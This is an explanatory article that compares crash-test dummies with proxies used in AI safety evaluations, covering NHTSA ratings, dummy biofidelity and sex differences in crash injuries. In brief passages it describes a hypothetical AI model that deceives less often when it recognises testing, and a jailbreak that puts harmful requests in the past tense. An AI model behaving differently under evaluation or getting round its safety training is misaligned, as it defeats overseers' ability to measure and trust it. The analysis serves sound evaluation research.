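# How unrepresentative test proxies hide real-world failures, from crash-test dummies to AI safety evaluations

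## What a proxy test measures and what it is taken to show

A safety test usually uses a stand-in for a person. Car makers and regulators crash vehicles with instrumented dummies in the seats because they cannot crash volunteers at 35 miles per hour. AI developers test language models on written prompts, staged tasks and simulated users, which are other language models told to play the person in the conversation. They use these because real users are slow to recruit and some could be harmed if the system failed. A proxy is anything that replaces the real person, user, task or setting in a test.

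Every proxy test relies on inference. An engineer measures forces in a dummy to infer something about drivers, and an AI developer counts bad answers to staged questions to infer something about the public. Even when the laboratory work is faultless, the conclusion can be false if the proxy differs from the people who later use the product or the conditions they use it in. Car safety researchers have had longer to work on this problem than AI developers, since crash dummies entered US regulations in the 1970s and simulated users are only a few years old.

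### A frontal crash test, from dummy to stars

On 8 April 2025, at a laboratory in East Liberty, Ohio, a new Nissan Murano ran into a rigid barrier at 56.66 km/h (just over 35 mph). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sponsors such crashes for its New Car Assessment Program, which gives new cars their star ratings. *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test* (Shultz, 2025) reports that the driver's seat held a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal crashes, in the size of an average man. The front passenger seat held one in the size of a small woman, at the 5th percentile. Each dummy supplied 47 channels of data from accelerometers in the head, chest and pelvis, a chest compression gauge, and load sensors in the neck, thighs and lower legs.

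A crash-test dummy's sensors measure accelerations, forces and distances, not injuries. Engineers use a rule called an injury criterion to turn these readings into an estimated chance of injury. For the neck, they divide the force along the neck and the bending moment by their respective critical values for that size of dummy, then add the results to get Nij. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives the chance of a serious neck injury as 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969 × Nij)). The data behind Nij came from paired tests on pigs and dummies, so the estimate depends on a second proxy, the pig. The curve for chest injury is based on sled tests on human cadavers, which NHTSA adjusted to an occupant aged 35.

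The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008) is meant to reduce deaths and injuries by limiting the forces and accelerations that dummies register. The Murano stayed under every threshold that Shultz lists. On the head injury criterion (HIC15), which is calculated from head acceleration over at most 15 milliseconds, the two dummies scored 186 and 373 against a threshold of 700. Meeting the thresholds does not guarantee safety, however. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimates a 5% risk of severe head injury at a score of 700. On NHTSA's curve, a neck reading exactly at its threshold of 1 corresponds to a 22% chance of serious injury.

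The star rating uses the same readings but grades them. NHTSA's curves turn the Murano's results into these chances of injury:

| Body region | Driver's reading | Driver's risk | Passenger's reading | Passenger's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (HIC15) | 186 | 0.1% | 373 | 1.9% |
| Neck (Nij) | 0.24 | 6.0% | 0.62 | 11.9% |
| Chest compression | 17.3 mm | 0.9% | 15.1 mm | 1.1% |
| Thigh force, worse leg | 2.06 kN | 0.9% | 1.91 kN | 1.3% |
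| Any of these | | 7.8% | | 15.6% |

NHTSA calculates the last row by treating the four injuries as independent events: 1 − (1 − head) × (1 − neck) × (1 − chest) × (1 − thigh). A risk under 10% earns five stars, 10 to 15% four, and 15 to 20% three, so the driver's seat gets five and the passenger's three. The two risks average 11.7%, which gives the car four stars for frontal crashes. The neck accounts for most of both totals, but the neck curve gives a 3.8% risk even at a reading of zero, so part of the driver's 7.8% does not depend on how the car performed.

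NHTSA's frontal crash rating comes from one barrier crash with two dummies, which is limited evidence for what the agency tells buyers. It says that five stars mean a chance of serious injury below 10%. It also says that buyers should compare frontal ratings only between cars within 250 pounds of each other, because hitting the barrier is equivalent to hitting a similar car head-on.

### An AI safety evaluation, from prompt to release

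AI systems are tested in much the same stages. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot sends people with signs of a heart attack to emergency care. The developer writes a case and tells a second language model to play a man with chest pain who believes he has heartburn. The chatbot answers over several turns and may have a search tool. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each conversation counts as a failure. If 6 out of 500 conversations fail, the failure rate is 1.2%, and the chatbot passes if the developer's rule for release allows 2%.

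The simulated patient plays the role of the dummy, and the grader plays the role of the injury criterion. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same chain as a task, its context (instructions, tools, the form of the user's message, any cue to the setting), a response, a scoring rule, an average score, and a safety claim that compares the rate in use with a threshold. The scoring rule must give the same response to the same task the same score in the test and in use, or else a shift in the grader will look like a shift in the model. According to the paper, developers spell out the last link, from the average score to the safety claim, least often in the "system cards" they publish with new models.

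### Fidelity, representativeness, repeatability and field data

Fidelity is how closely a proxy's response matches that of the real thing under the same conditions. In crash dummies it is called biofidelity, and engineers measure it one body region at a time. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) describes matched tests, in which researchers apply the same load to a donated human body and a dummy and compare the forces and deflections. A BioRank score can then show how far the dummy's response is from the average human response, relative to the variation among the bodies. The simulated man with chest pain has high fidelity if he leaves out, misremembers and plays down the same things that real patients do.

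A test is representative when its proxies and conditions match those met in use, in the right proportions. Until NHTSA revised its frontal crash rating in 2008, it used average-sized male dummies in both front seats. Crash records showed that belted front passengers under 65 inches tall had a 33% higher risk of moderate or worse injury in full frontal crashes than mid-sized ones, and NHTSA put a small female dummy in the passenger seat. Even a more lifelike male dummy could not have represented these shorter passengers. AI tests have similar gaps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test with only the American questions would have been of very little use to an Ethiopian user.

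The crash records in that story are field data, meaning records of what happens in real use. NHTSA keeps several databases of crash records, some covering fatal crashes and others covering injuries in detail. The equivalent for a chatbot is a log of real conversations after release.

A test is repeatable if it gives the same result when run again under the same conditions. NHTSA checks repeatability separately from biofidelity, along with reproducibility across dummies of the same design, so that a result reflects the vehicle and not the quirks of one dummy. The chatbot test is repeatable if a second batch of 500 conversations fails at about the same rate as the first.

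A test can be repeatable and still wrong, because repeating it only compares the proxy with itself. In a conference paper, Digges describes such an error in the chest of the Hybrid III crash-test dummy. One gauge measures compression at a single point, and it reads low if the shoulder belt lies away from that point. Digges cites an estimate that proper belt placement in NHTSA's tests would raise the typical reading by 49%. A laboratory that misplaces the belt the same way in every test will get consistently low readings. Correcting an error of that size would raise the Murano driver's calculated chest injury risk from 0.9% to 2.9%. Neither seat would lose a star, since neck injury risk makes up most of both totals, but a car with higher chest readings could lose one.

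With more simulated conversations, the developer could estimate more precisely how often the chatbot fails simulated patients, but not how often it fails real ones. Six failures in 500 conversations put the true rate for simulated patients between about 0.4% and 2.6%, so it could exceed the 2% limit. With 50,000 conversations and the same failure rate, the developer could narrow the range to between 1.1% and 1.3%.

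### Four ways a test misleads

A proxy may respond differently from the real thing. When NHTSA tried adult dummies in the back seat in frontal crashes, the preliminary results did not match what happened to real passengers there. In 2008 the agency kept the back seat out of the frontal rating until it understood why.

That decision led directly to a different fault, which was leaving out people or conditions. A crash rating based on tests with no dummy in the back seat doesn't measure how well the car protects people sitting there, however good the dummies in front are. Similarly, a test in which every simulated patient writes fluent English doesn't show how a system performs with patients who don't.

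A test can use representative people and conditions and still not measure the harm that occurs. NHTSA's instruments register forces on the dummies' feet, but the frontal star rating covers only the head, neck, chest and upper leg, so a car could get five stars even if the crash would break its occupants' ankles. Similarly, the chatbot's grader might check that each reply mentions emergency care, but not whether a frightened man would understand from it that he should go now.

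Finally, a product may score well because it is adapted to the test. Makers can tune a car to the one speed, barrier and dummy they know it will face. In model year 1979, fewer than 30% of the cars tested would have earned four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test; by 2007, 98% did. Cars did become much safer over those years, but the star ratings alone don't show how much of the improvement was specific to this type of crash. An AI model can also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model deceives in 5% of test runs, which is below the 10% limit, but its rate in use is 25%.

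Each fault needs a different repair. A more lifelike dummy in the driver's seat won't show what happens to a passenger in the back. If passenger dummies are added, ankle injuries will still go uncounted if no criterion covers them.

### The arithmetic of a missing group

The damage from leaving people out is easy to calculate, provided somebody knows the numbers. The failure rate in the field is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of users times its failure rate. Suppose a product fails 1% of the time for 70% of its users and 4% of the time for the other 30%:

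0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 4% = 0.7% + 1.2% = 1.9%

A test of the first group alone gives a failure rate of 1%. If a million people each use the product once, the developer expects 10,000 failures but gets 19,000, and 12,000 of those happen to people the test left out.

The error is the missing group's share times the difference between the two failure rates, here 30% times 3 points, or 0.9 points. A small missing group can therefore distort the estimate as much as a large one. For example, 3% of users with a failure rate of 31% would produce the same error. If both groups fail at the same rate, leaving one out causes no error. An unrepresentative test can thus give an accurate estimate, but nobody can tell whether it does without some data on the group it omits.

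Testing groups in the wrong proportions is less serious than leaving one out, because a developer who has tested both groups can reweight the results once it knows who its users are. NHTSA similarly weights types of crash, giving frontal crashes 5/12 of a car's overall score, side crashes 4/12 and rollovers 3/12, in line with their shares of injuries to belted occupants. General Motors proposed also weighting the driver more heavily, since most cars carry no passenger, but NHTSA refused because carmakers would then have less reason to protect people in the other seats.

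Averages hide differences between settings as well as between people. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One always shows a certain behaviour in test-like settings and never in settings like real use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of settings, each scores 50%, and extra runs can't distinguish them unless the settings are scored separately.

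### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025, describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. The gap arises partly because multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, and because some models have seen the test questions in their training data. It also arises because testers cannot anticipate every situation. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a variation that a tester could easily fail to include.

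The report's best evidence from real use is a medical study of more than 300,000 interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Good scores therefore do not rule out unsafe answers. This finding alone does not give the size of the gap between test and real-world performance, which would require comparing failure rates from both, scored by the same rule.

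The other example from Bengio and colleagues comes closer to a controlled comparison. Researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The instructions for making answers warmer, reproduced in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy, offer reassurance and write like a trusted friend while keeping every factual detail unchanged. According to Bengio and colleagues, the warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

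Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only during deployment, which goes slightly further than the example supports. The researchers found the errors by experiment, without releasing the warm models to the public, so a developer could also have found them before release. The standard benchmarks missed the errors because they did not measure the harm that the change in tone had caused.

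## The small female dummy and how its likeness to a body is scored

The small dummy in the Murano's passenger seat was a Hybrid III 5th-percentile female. It is 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds (49 kg). Only about one American woman in twenty is that small. Its designers worked mainly from data on men. Because crash records show that women and men face different injury risks, NHTSA has spent more than a decade on a replacement, the THOR-05F. The agency has also scored both dummies against human bodies.

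### From an average man to a small woman

Vogel (2026), in *You Can't Learn A Lot from a Dummy*, traces car-crash dummies to Samuel Alderson, whose 1968 model copied the weight distribution of an average male body. General Motors combined that design with a competitor's in 1971 and by 1976 had developed it into the Hybrid III, which had 41 channels of data, up from eight in its predecessor. Engineers also scaled the mid-size male dummy down to represent a 5th-percentile woman and up to represent a 95th-percentile man.

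In *Biomechanical Response Requirements Manual* (2017), Lee, Parent and colleagues state that scaling assumes muscle and bone have about the same density and stiffness in all adults, whatever their size or sex, so only dimensions matter. For example, a small woman's head is 93% as long from front to back as an average man's, 92% as wide and 87% as high. If the head acts as a spring when the forehead is struck, its stiffness is proportional to the area struck divided by the depth behind it, so her head is 0.92 × 0.87 / 0.93 = 0.86 times as stiff as his. Force is stiffness times compression, and compression scales with depth, which gives 0.86 × 0.93 = 0.80. Engineers therefore expect 80% of the force when a proportionally lighter impactor strikes her head at the same speed.

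For the Hybrid III female, the designers used a single scale factor of 0.931 in all three directions, which implies a head about 7% too tall. Better measurements can correct an error like that but not the assumption about tissue, and a scale factor based on size cannot capture differences between a woman and a man of the same size.

NHTSA added the dummy to its regulations in 2000 for use under a new airbag rule. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5TH Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) describes its use under Standard No. 208 in frontal crashes and in static tests where an airbag deploys near a dummy that is out of its normal position. In these compliance crashes, the dummy is used in both front seats, with and without a seat belt. In the star-rating crash, it sits only in the front passenger's seat. Another small female dummy, the SID-IIsD, sits behind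 the driver in the side barrier test and in the driver's seat in the side pole test. Vogel objects that female dummies occupy the driver's seat in only one test, which is true of the star ratings but not of the compliance crashes.

### From donated bodies to a BioRank score

To score a dummy, researchers first need a human response to compare it with. For the upper chest, they drive a flat-faced 14 kg impactor into the breastbone of a donated body at 4.3 metres per second, a little under 10 mph, and record the force and chest compression throughout the impact. They repeat this with several bodies, then strike the dummy in the same way.

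The human curves differ in height and timing because the bodies differ. *A Methodology for Generating Objective Targets for Quantitatively Assessing the Biofidelity*, by Rhule, Donnelly and colleagues, explains how to combine them. Researchers first adjust each curve to the body size that the dummy represents. They then shift the curves in time to align them as closely as possible, because averaging peaks that occur at different times can give a low, broad hump that no single body produced. Finally, they average the curves point by point and calculate the standard deviation, which measures how far individual curves typically lie from the average. The response corridor is the band within one standard deviation of the average.

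Rhule, Maltese and colleagues had introduced the score itself in *Development of a New Biofidelity Ranking System for Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2002). At each moment, they square the gap between the dummy's reading and the human average. They divide the sum of these squares by the sum of the squared standard deviations, then take the square root:

BioRank = √[ Σ (dummy − human average)² ÷ Σ (human standard deviation)² ]

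The result is in multiples of the human standard deviation. A dummy that matched the average exactly would score 0, and one that followed the edge of the corridor throughout would score 1.

Suppose researchers measure chest compression at four moments and test two dummies, one with a stiff chest and one with a softer chest. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Time | Human average | Standard deviation | Stiff dummy | Softer dummy |
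|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 9 mm |
| 20 ms | 25 mm | 4 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 30 ms | 35 mm | 5 mm | 13 mm | 28 mm |
| 40 ms | 20 mm | 2 mm | 8 mm | 15 mm |

The squared standard deviations add up to 4 + 16 + 25 + 4 = 49. The stiff dummy differs from the average by 6, 15, 22 and 12 mm, and the squares add up to 36 + 225 + 484 + 144 = 889. Its score is √(889/49) = 4.26. The softer dummy differs by 1, 5, 7 and 5 mm, so its score is √(100/49) = 1.43.

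The score depends on how much the bodies vary as well as on the dummy. If the bodies had varied twice as much, both scores would have halved, to 2.13 and 0.71, even though neither dummy had changed. A low score can therefore come from a lifelike dummy or from a wide corridor. Researchers also have few bodies to work with. Rhule, Donnelly and colleagues give an example corridor for chest compression that is based on three.

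Lee and colleagues set a target score of less than 2 for each body region. They argue that a dummy meeting this target responds as much like the corridor as another human subject would. The standard is fairly generous, since the squared scores of people from the same population average 1, and for a single normally distributed reading only about one person in twenty lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. The manual rates scores up to 1 as excellent, from 1 to 2 as good, from 2 to 3 as marginal and above 3 as poor, following a scale that Rhule and other researchers published in 2009.

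In 2002, the researchers weighted each test by the number of bodies its data came from and by how closely it resembled regulatory crashes. They dropped the weights in 2009 because critics found them subjective. They now average the signal scores within each test, then the test scores within each body region.

They also found that the formula could penalise a late response almost as heavily as a missing one. In an example from Rhule, Donnelly and colleagues, a dummy that reproduced the human force peak too late scored 1.44, while two dummies with almost no peak scored 1.52 and 1.66. When the researchers aligned the curves in time, the late dummy's score improved to 1.09 and the other two barely changed. Their revised method scores shape and timing separately, then combines the two, so a late response can still worsen a dummy's score. Timing matters because a modern airbag and seat belt have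 to act within a few hundredths of a second.

### The THOR-05F against the Hybrid III

*NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for both small female dummies. NHTSA's public handout, *THOR 5th Percentile Female*, rates the same six body regions in words. The last column below applies the 2017 manual's scale to the older dummy.

| Body region | THOR-05F score | Handout | Hybrid III score | Handout | 2017 scale |
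|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.05 | Excellent | 1.77 | Good | Good |
| Neck | 1.11 | Excellent | 2.08 | Poor | Marginal |
| Shoulder | 0.71 | Excellent | 2.14 | Poor | Marginal |
| Chest | 1.50 | Good | 4.25 | Poor | Poor |
| Abdomen | 1.69 | Good | 3.36 | Poor | Poor |
| Lower limbs | 1.22 | Good | 2.35 | Poor | Marginal |
| Average | 1.21 | | 2.66 | | |

The handout rates the Hybrid III poor in five of the six body regions. On the manual's scale, it is poor only in the chest and abdomen, while the neck, shoulder and lower limbs narrowly miss the target. The handout also rates the new dummy's head and neck excellent, but they would be good on the manual's scale. The scores are stronger evidence for replacing the Hybrid III than the labels are, since its chest response is more than four human standard deviations from the average.

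A BioRank score gives the size of an error but not its direction. A car buyer can't use it to work out whether the 15.1 mm of chest compression measured in the Murano's passenger dummy is more or less than a small woman would experience. An injury criterion fitted to a dummy's own readings can compensate for a consistent error, but only under loads similar to those engineers used to derive it.

The older dummy's poor scores may come partly from the Hybrid III design itself, and not only from scaling. In *Biofidelity Evaluation of the THOR and Hybrid III 50th Percentile Male*, Parent, Craig and Moorhouse rated the average male Hybrid III good on internal biofidelity, which covers the responses that best predict injury. They rated it only marginal on external biofidelity, which is how closely a dummy's load on the car matches a human body's. However, the male and female scores come from different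 sets of tests.

Some of the human data behind the new dummy's scores come from men. In 2017, Lee and colleagues had so little data on small women that they scaled the THOR-05F's response requirements down from those for an average man. NHTSA now has an upper-chest corridor from six small female bodies, but for the lower chest it still scales down data from seven male bodies. The THOR-05F scored between 1.70 and 1.89 on the three upper-chest measures against the female corridor, and 1.51 for force and 0.48 for compression against the scaled male corridor. The two tests strike different parts of the chest, so the gap may be unrelated to the choice of corridor. Still, a low score against scaled male data is weaker evidence that the dummy responds like a woman than a low score against female data would be.

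The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release announcing the design, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025), describes the dummy's shape and response as "based on female bodies". The handout also makes the more careful claim that designers used "a much greater percentage of female data" than for the Hybrid III.

Most of these scores come from tests that strike a single part of the body. Lee and colleagues warn that doing well in such tests does not guarantee good biofidelity overall. In January 2026, NHTSA was still running sled tests of the whole dummy.

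### Repeatability and durability

A lifelike dummy is of little use if two copies give different readings, or if it breaks. NHTSA tested the THOR-05F for both problems.

To check repeatability, the agency tested three THOR-05Fs in its own laboratory and one at three outside laboratories. The dummies went through 15 kinds of test, from the forehead to the heel, or 19 counting left and right sides separately. Technicians ran six series, repeating each of the 19 tests five times per series, for 570 tests in all. For each measurement they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The agency set a limit of 10%. In 30 blows to the upper chest, the peak force averaged 1,995 newtons with a standard deviation of 89, or 4.5%. The face test came closest to the limit, at 9.5%.

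NHTSA used these results to set 42 qualification corridors, which are easy to confuse with response corridors. A qualification corridor extends 10% either side of the dummy's own average. For that upper-chest force, it runs from 1,796 to 2,195 newtons. Laboratories use it to check that their dummy responds like others of the same design, so a dummy could pass even if it responded nothing like a human body.

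Copies of the Hybrid III female have differed enough to affect test results. A foam-filled vinyl jacket covers the dummy's chest, and NHTSA acknowledges that for years after 2000 no manufacturer made a jacket that met the official specification. The official drawings were also inconsistent about the position of the breasts. In the mid-2000s, Transport Canada found that dummies from the two manufacturers gave different chest compression readings in barrier crashes. From about 2006, NHTSA ran its compliance tests with whichever brand the carmaker had used to certify the car. It did not adopt a common jacket specification until January 2025.

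Durability often conflicts with biofidelity, especially in a small chest, because ribs that bend as easily as a small woman's are also easier to damage. The first THOR-05F design did well in the front seats in six full car crashes, three at 30 km/h and three at 56 km/h. Sled tests of the back seat, also at 56 km/h, exposed a weakness that the front-seat crashes had not. The dummy's ribs bent permanently, sensors broke and the engineers lost data. The seat belt in the sled tests had no pretensioner to take up slack and no load limiter to cap the force on the chest.

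NHTSA redesigned the chest in 2023, changing its materials, geometry and sensor positions. Engineers then repeated the back-seat test, and no measured distance between points on the ribs changed by as much as 3 mm. They also raised the energy of the pendulum blows by up to 30% without causing damage. The stronger chest has a BioRank score of 1.5, against 1.4 for the original, so the redesign reduced biofidelity only slightly.

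The WorldSID-05F, a new small female dummy for side impacts, has been harder to develop. Its chest was not lifelike enough, and its pelvic bones did not stay in place inside the flesh. The first redesigned parts were not durable, so NHTSA and the manufacturer turned to a different rib material.

### From the first prototypes to a federal rule

When Congress set NHTSA's budget for 2022, a House committee remarked that the agency had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years. NHTSA and Humanetics, the leading dummy manufacturer, built three THOR-05F prototypes between 2015 and 2018, and the agency tested them until 2022. Its *Biofidelity Report of the THOR 5th Percentile Anthropomorphic Test Device* gives one of them an overall score below 2 across 23 test conditions. Work on the new chest lasted until 2024, and a second round of testing followed in 2024 and 2025.

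On 20 November 2025 the US government announced the release of the THOR-05F's design documents, so that manufacturers could build the dummy and carmakers could start using it. It has more than 150 sensors, about three times as many as the Hybrid III. The release did not add the dummy to any official test, but the US Department of Transportation said it would consider it for star ratings and safety standards after publishing a final rule.

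In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA listed the injury criteria, the seating procedures and an updated biofidelity report as still in progress. It was developing injury criteria for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, thigh, shin and ankle. Without them, a laboratory can measure how far the new dummy's chest compresses but cannot convert the reading into a chance of serious injury. It can't use the Hybrid III's injury risk curves unchanged, because the two dummies' chests respond differently to the same load. Without agreed seating procedures, laboratories could place the dummy at different distances from the steering wheel. NHTSA planned to crash the same car models with each dummy, partly to check that the new injury limits were reasonable.

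Rules on dummies can take years to change. In 2023 NHTSA proposed adding the average male version, the THOR-50M, to the list of approved dummies, and planned a separate proposal to use it in Standard No. 208. The agency was still considering comments on the first proposal as of its 2026 report.

Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* gives 2027 or 2028 as NHTSA's target for completing the THOR-05F rule. Humanetics sells dummies, so it has an interest in early adoption. As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have proposed the rule. In May 2026, Vogel was still urging the agency to require the THOR-05F in star-rating tests. The podcast episode *America needs fat dummies* (September 2026) described federal crash tests as still relying on a male dummy that is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 170 pounds.

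### The missing average woman

Even a perfect THOR-05F would represent a very small woman. According to Government Accountability Office figures cited by Vogel, the average American woman is 5 feet 4 inches tall and weighs 161 pounds, making her five inches taller and 53 pounds heavier than the Hybrid III female. Even a woman at the 25th percentile, at 5 feet 2 inches and 137 pounds, is much larger than the dummy.

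A small female dummy is useful because short women sit closer to the steering wheel and the padding in front of their knees. In the crash cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed, their neck injuries often came from a belt and airbag acting on someone who sat close. Tests with a mid-size male dummy could easily miss that danger. Engineers can also infer that a car which protects both a small woman and an average man will protect people of sizes in between, but only if risk changes steadily with size and women and men of the same size respond alike. Tests with the two existing dummies can't establish either condition.

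In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) compared dummies of an average woman and an average man at 16 km/h. The seats came from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, which had shown significant differences in how well they protected women's and men's necks in real crashes. The dummies moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that testing only one doesn't adequately show how the other would respond. The study is small, with two seats and one low speed. It also didn't include a small female dummy, so it can't show how well one would represent an average woman, especially in a frontal crash.

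NHTSA has not decided whether it needs an average female dummy. It says more frontal sled tests are needed to produce response corridors for average women, and that the data would help it decide. Meanwhile, it is supporting development of a computer model of an average woman's body. Its researchers have used such models to study how differences among mid-size women affect injury risk, and to look for belts and airbags that minimise brain and chest injuries. Other organisations have developed the EvaRID, a prototype average female dummy for rear impacts, which NHTSA plans to assess further.

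NHTSA is also collecting data from women aged 70 or older and women with obesity, whose bodies may respond differently from those of younger or lighter women. Building a physical dummy for each group would be expensive. Michigan Public's *Built to spill* puts the price of a single dummy at hundreds of thousands of dollars to more than $1 million. A computer model is easier to adapt to different bodies, but engineers still need response corridors from real people to check whether it is right.

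## Women's injuries in real crashes and how much the dummies explain

In US crash records, women are more likely than men to be moderately injured in similar crashes, especially in the legs and feet. They have also been more likely to die, but in the newest cars that difference has shrunk so much that researchers can no longer tell it from zero. Higher injury rates are what one would expect if engineers' poor models of women had made cars less safe for them. But the records don't directly show how much the dummies contributed, because women and men also differ in the vehicles they drive, the crashes they have, how they sit and how their bodies respond to force.

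### Four studies of injuries

Most US studies draw on the National Automotive Sampling System, a NHTSA programme that investigated a sample of police-reported crashes each year. It graded each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) through 2 (moderate) and 3 (serious) to 6 (maximal). Researchers usually report odds, which are the chance of injury divided by the chance of escaping it. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that women's odds are one and a half times men's.

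*Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) found that belted women drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes from 1998 to 2008. *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* (Forman, Poplin and colleagues, 2019) found larger differences between belted men and women in the front seats in frontal crashes, including odds of ankle injury 3.8 times as high for women, but it controlled for relatively few other factors.

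Researchers at IIHS then asked how much of the difference came from the vehicles and the crashes. In *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) compared women and men without controls, then repeated the analysis on "compatible" frontal crashes in which an airbag deployed. Automotive Fleet's *Vehicle Injury Risks are Higher for Women* describes these as single-vehicle crashes, or two-vehicle crashes where a mismatch in size or weight would have made little difference. In the second analysis, women's odds of serious injury fell from nearly twice men's to about the same. Their odds of moderate injury were still more than twice as high, mostly because of injuries to the arms and legs. The researchers found no significant difference between women and men in side crashes.

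NHTSA researchers Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) used a broader sample in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, adding crashes from 2017 to 2022 and including everyone aged 13 or over, belted or not, in any seat. They studied 25 kinds of injury in six groups of crashes: frontal, near-side, far-side, rear, all four of these together, and rollovers. They fitted a separate model to each of the 150 combinations to estimate women's odds of injury relative to men's, holding constant up to 22 other factors, such as age, height, belt use, seat, change in speed and the relative weight of the vehicles.

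The odds ratios for frontal crashes are:

| Study | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Forman and colleagues | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, no controls | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, compatible crashes | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| Craig and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.16 |

The last two figures for serious injury are not significantly different from 1, so chance could account for them. All the figures for moderate injury are significantly above 1, but they range from 1.46 to 3.1.

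Craig and colleagues suggest several reasons why their figures are lower, including newer cars and the unbelted people in their sample. Including unbelted people seems to have made little difference. In all crashes except rollovers, the odds ratio for moderate injury was 1.39 for everyone and 1.47 for belted people alone. Missing data mattered more. About 68% of people's records lacked at least one item the models needed, and 47% had no estimate of the change in speed. The researchers filled each gap with a value from a similar person, and repeated this ten times to allow for the uncertainty. Without the filled-in values, the odds ratio for moderate injury was 1.85 instead of 1.39, and the one for foot and ankle injuries was 4.22 instead of 2.17. Women had higher odds of injury either way, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers handle missing data.

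### From odds to risk

Craig and colleagues found 46% higher odds of moderate or worse injury for women in frontal crashes, and 128% higher odds for the foot and ankle. NHTSA reported both as higher "risk" in a press release. Odds and risk are nearly equal when an injury is rare, but the difference grows as the injury becomes more common.

The study's counts can be used to convert these odds to risks. About 6.2% of men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury, so their odds were 6.2 / 93.8 = 0.066. Odds 46% higher are 0.096, which corresponds to a risk of 0.096 / 1.096 = 8.8%, or 42% above the men's risk. Only 0.6% of men had a moderate foot or ankle injury, so odds 128% higher mean a risk 126% higher. If half of the men had been injured, 46% higher odds would have meant a risk of 59%, only 19% above the men's 50%. NHTSA's wording is therefore wrong in principle, but it makes little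 difference here because few of the men were injured. Per thousand people in frontal crashes, roughly 26 more women than men were injured, about 8 of them with foot or ankle injuries.

These conversions are approximate because the odds ratios come from models with controls, while the men's risk comes from simple counts. In those counts, 7.4% of women in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury, only 20% higher than the men's rate. Controls widened the difference here but narrowed it in the IIHS analysis. They can do either because women tend to be in lighter vehicles, which raises their raw injury rate, but also wear seat belts slightly more often (86% against 83%), which lowers it.

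### What 39 significant results out of 150 mean

Women had significantly higher odds than men in 39 of the 150 models, or 26%. Women's odds were also higher in another 81 models and men's were higher in the remaining 30, but none of these differences was significant.

The 26% is the share of statistical models, 39 of 150, that found a significantly higher risk for women. It does not mean that women are at higher risk in a quarter of crashes, or that the other models show equal protection. For foot and ankle injuries in rear crashes, the data are consistent with women having anywhere from a seventh of men's odds to more than five times men's odds. If sex made no difference, about seven or eight of the 150 models would still reach significance by chance, and some of those would show a lower risk for women. The models overlap, so they are not 150 separate pieces of evidence, but 39 significant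 results in one direction and none in the other are hard to attribute to chance.

An earlier version of the study, from 2023, found that women had higher odds of injury to particular body regions about as often as men did. Craig and colleagues later found a mistake in it. For instance, they had compared people with moderate head injuries only with people who had minor ones, leaving out everyone whose head was unhurt. After they included the uninjured and made some other improvements, the results shifted towards women having higher odds.

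The difference also depends on severity. In frontal crashes, the odds ratio for women compared with men falls from 1.46 for moderate or worse injuries to 1.16 for serious or worse, 1.03 for severe or worse and 0.82 for deaths. Only the result for moderate or worse injuries is statistically significant. In rollovers, women have significantly higher odds of serious as well as moderate injuries, but only about 4% of the people in the sample were in rollovers.

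### The narrowing gap in deaths

NHTSA has a better source for deaths, a census of every fatal crash on US public roads since 1975. Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022) used 255,566 vehicles from it in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*. Each vehicle had a driver and a front passenger with the same belt use and access to airbags, and at least one of the two died.

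Their method, called double-pair comparison, uses one person in the car to gauge how severe the crash was. Suppose that, in crashes where the front passenger is a man, 60 women drivers die for every 100 passengers who die with a woman driving, and 50 men drivers die for every 100 passengers who die with a man driving. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, so women drivers would be 20% more likely to die than men in similar crashes. If men simply had more violent crashes, more of their passengers would die too, so the ratio would largely correct for the difference. Noh and colleagues combined this method with regression models to account for age.

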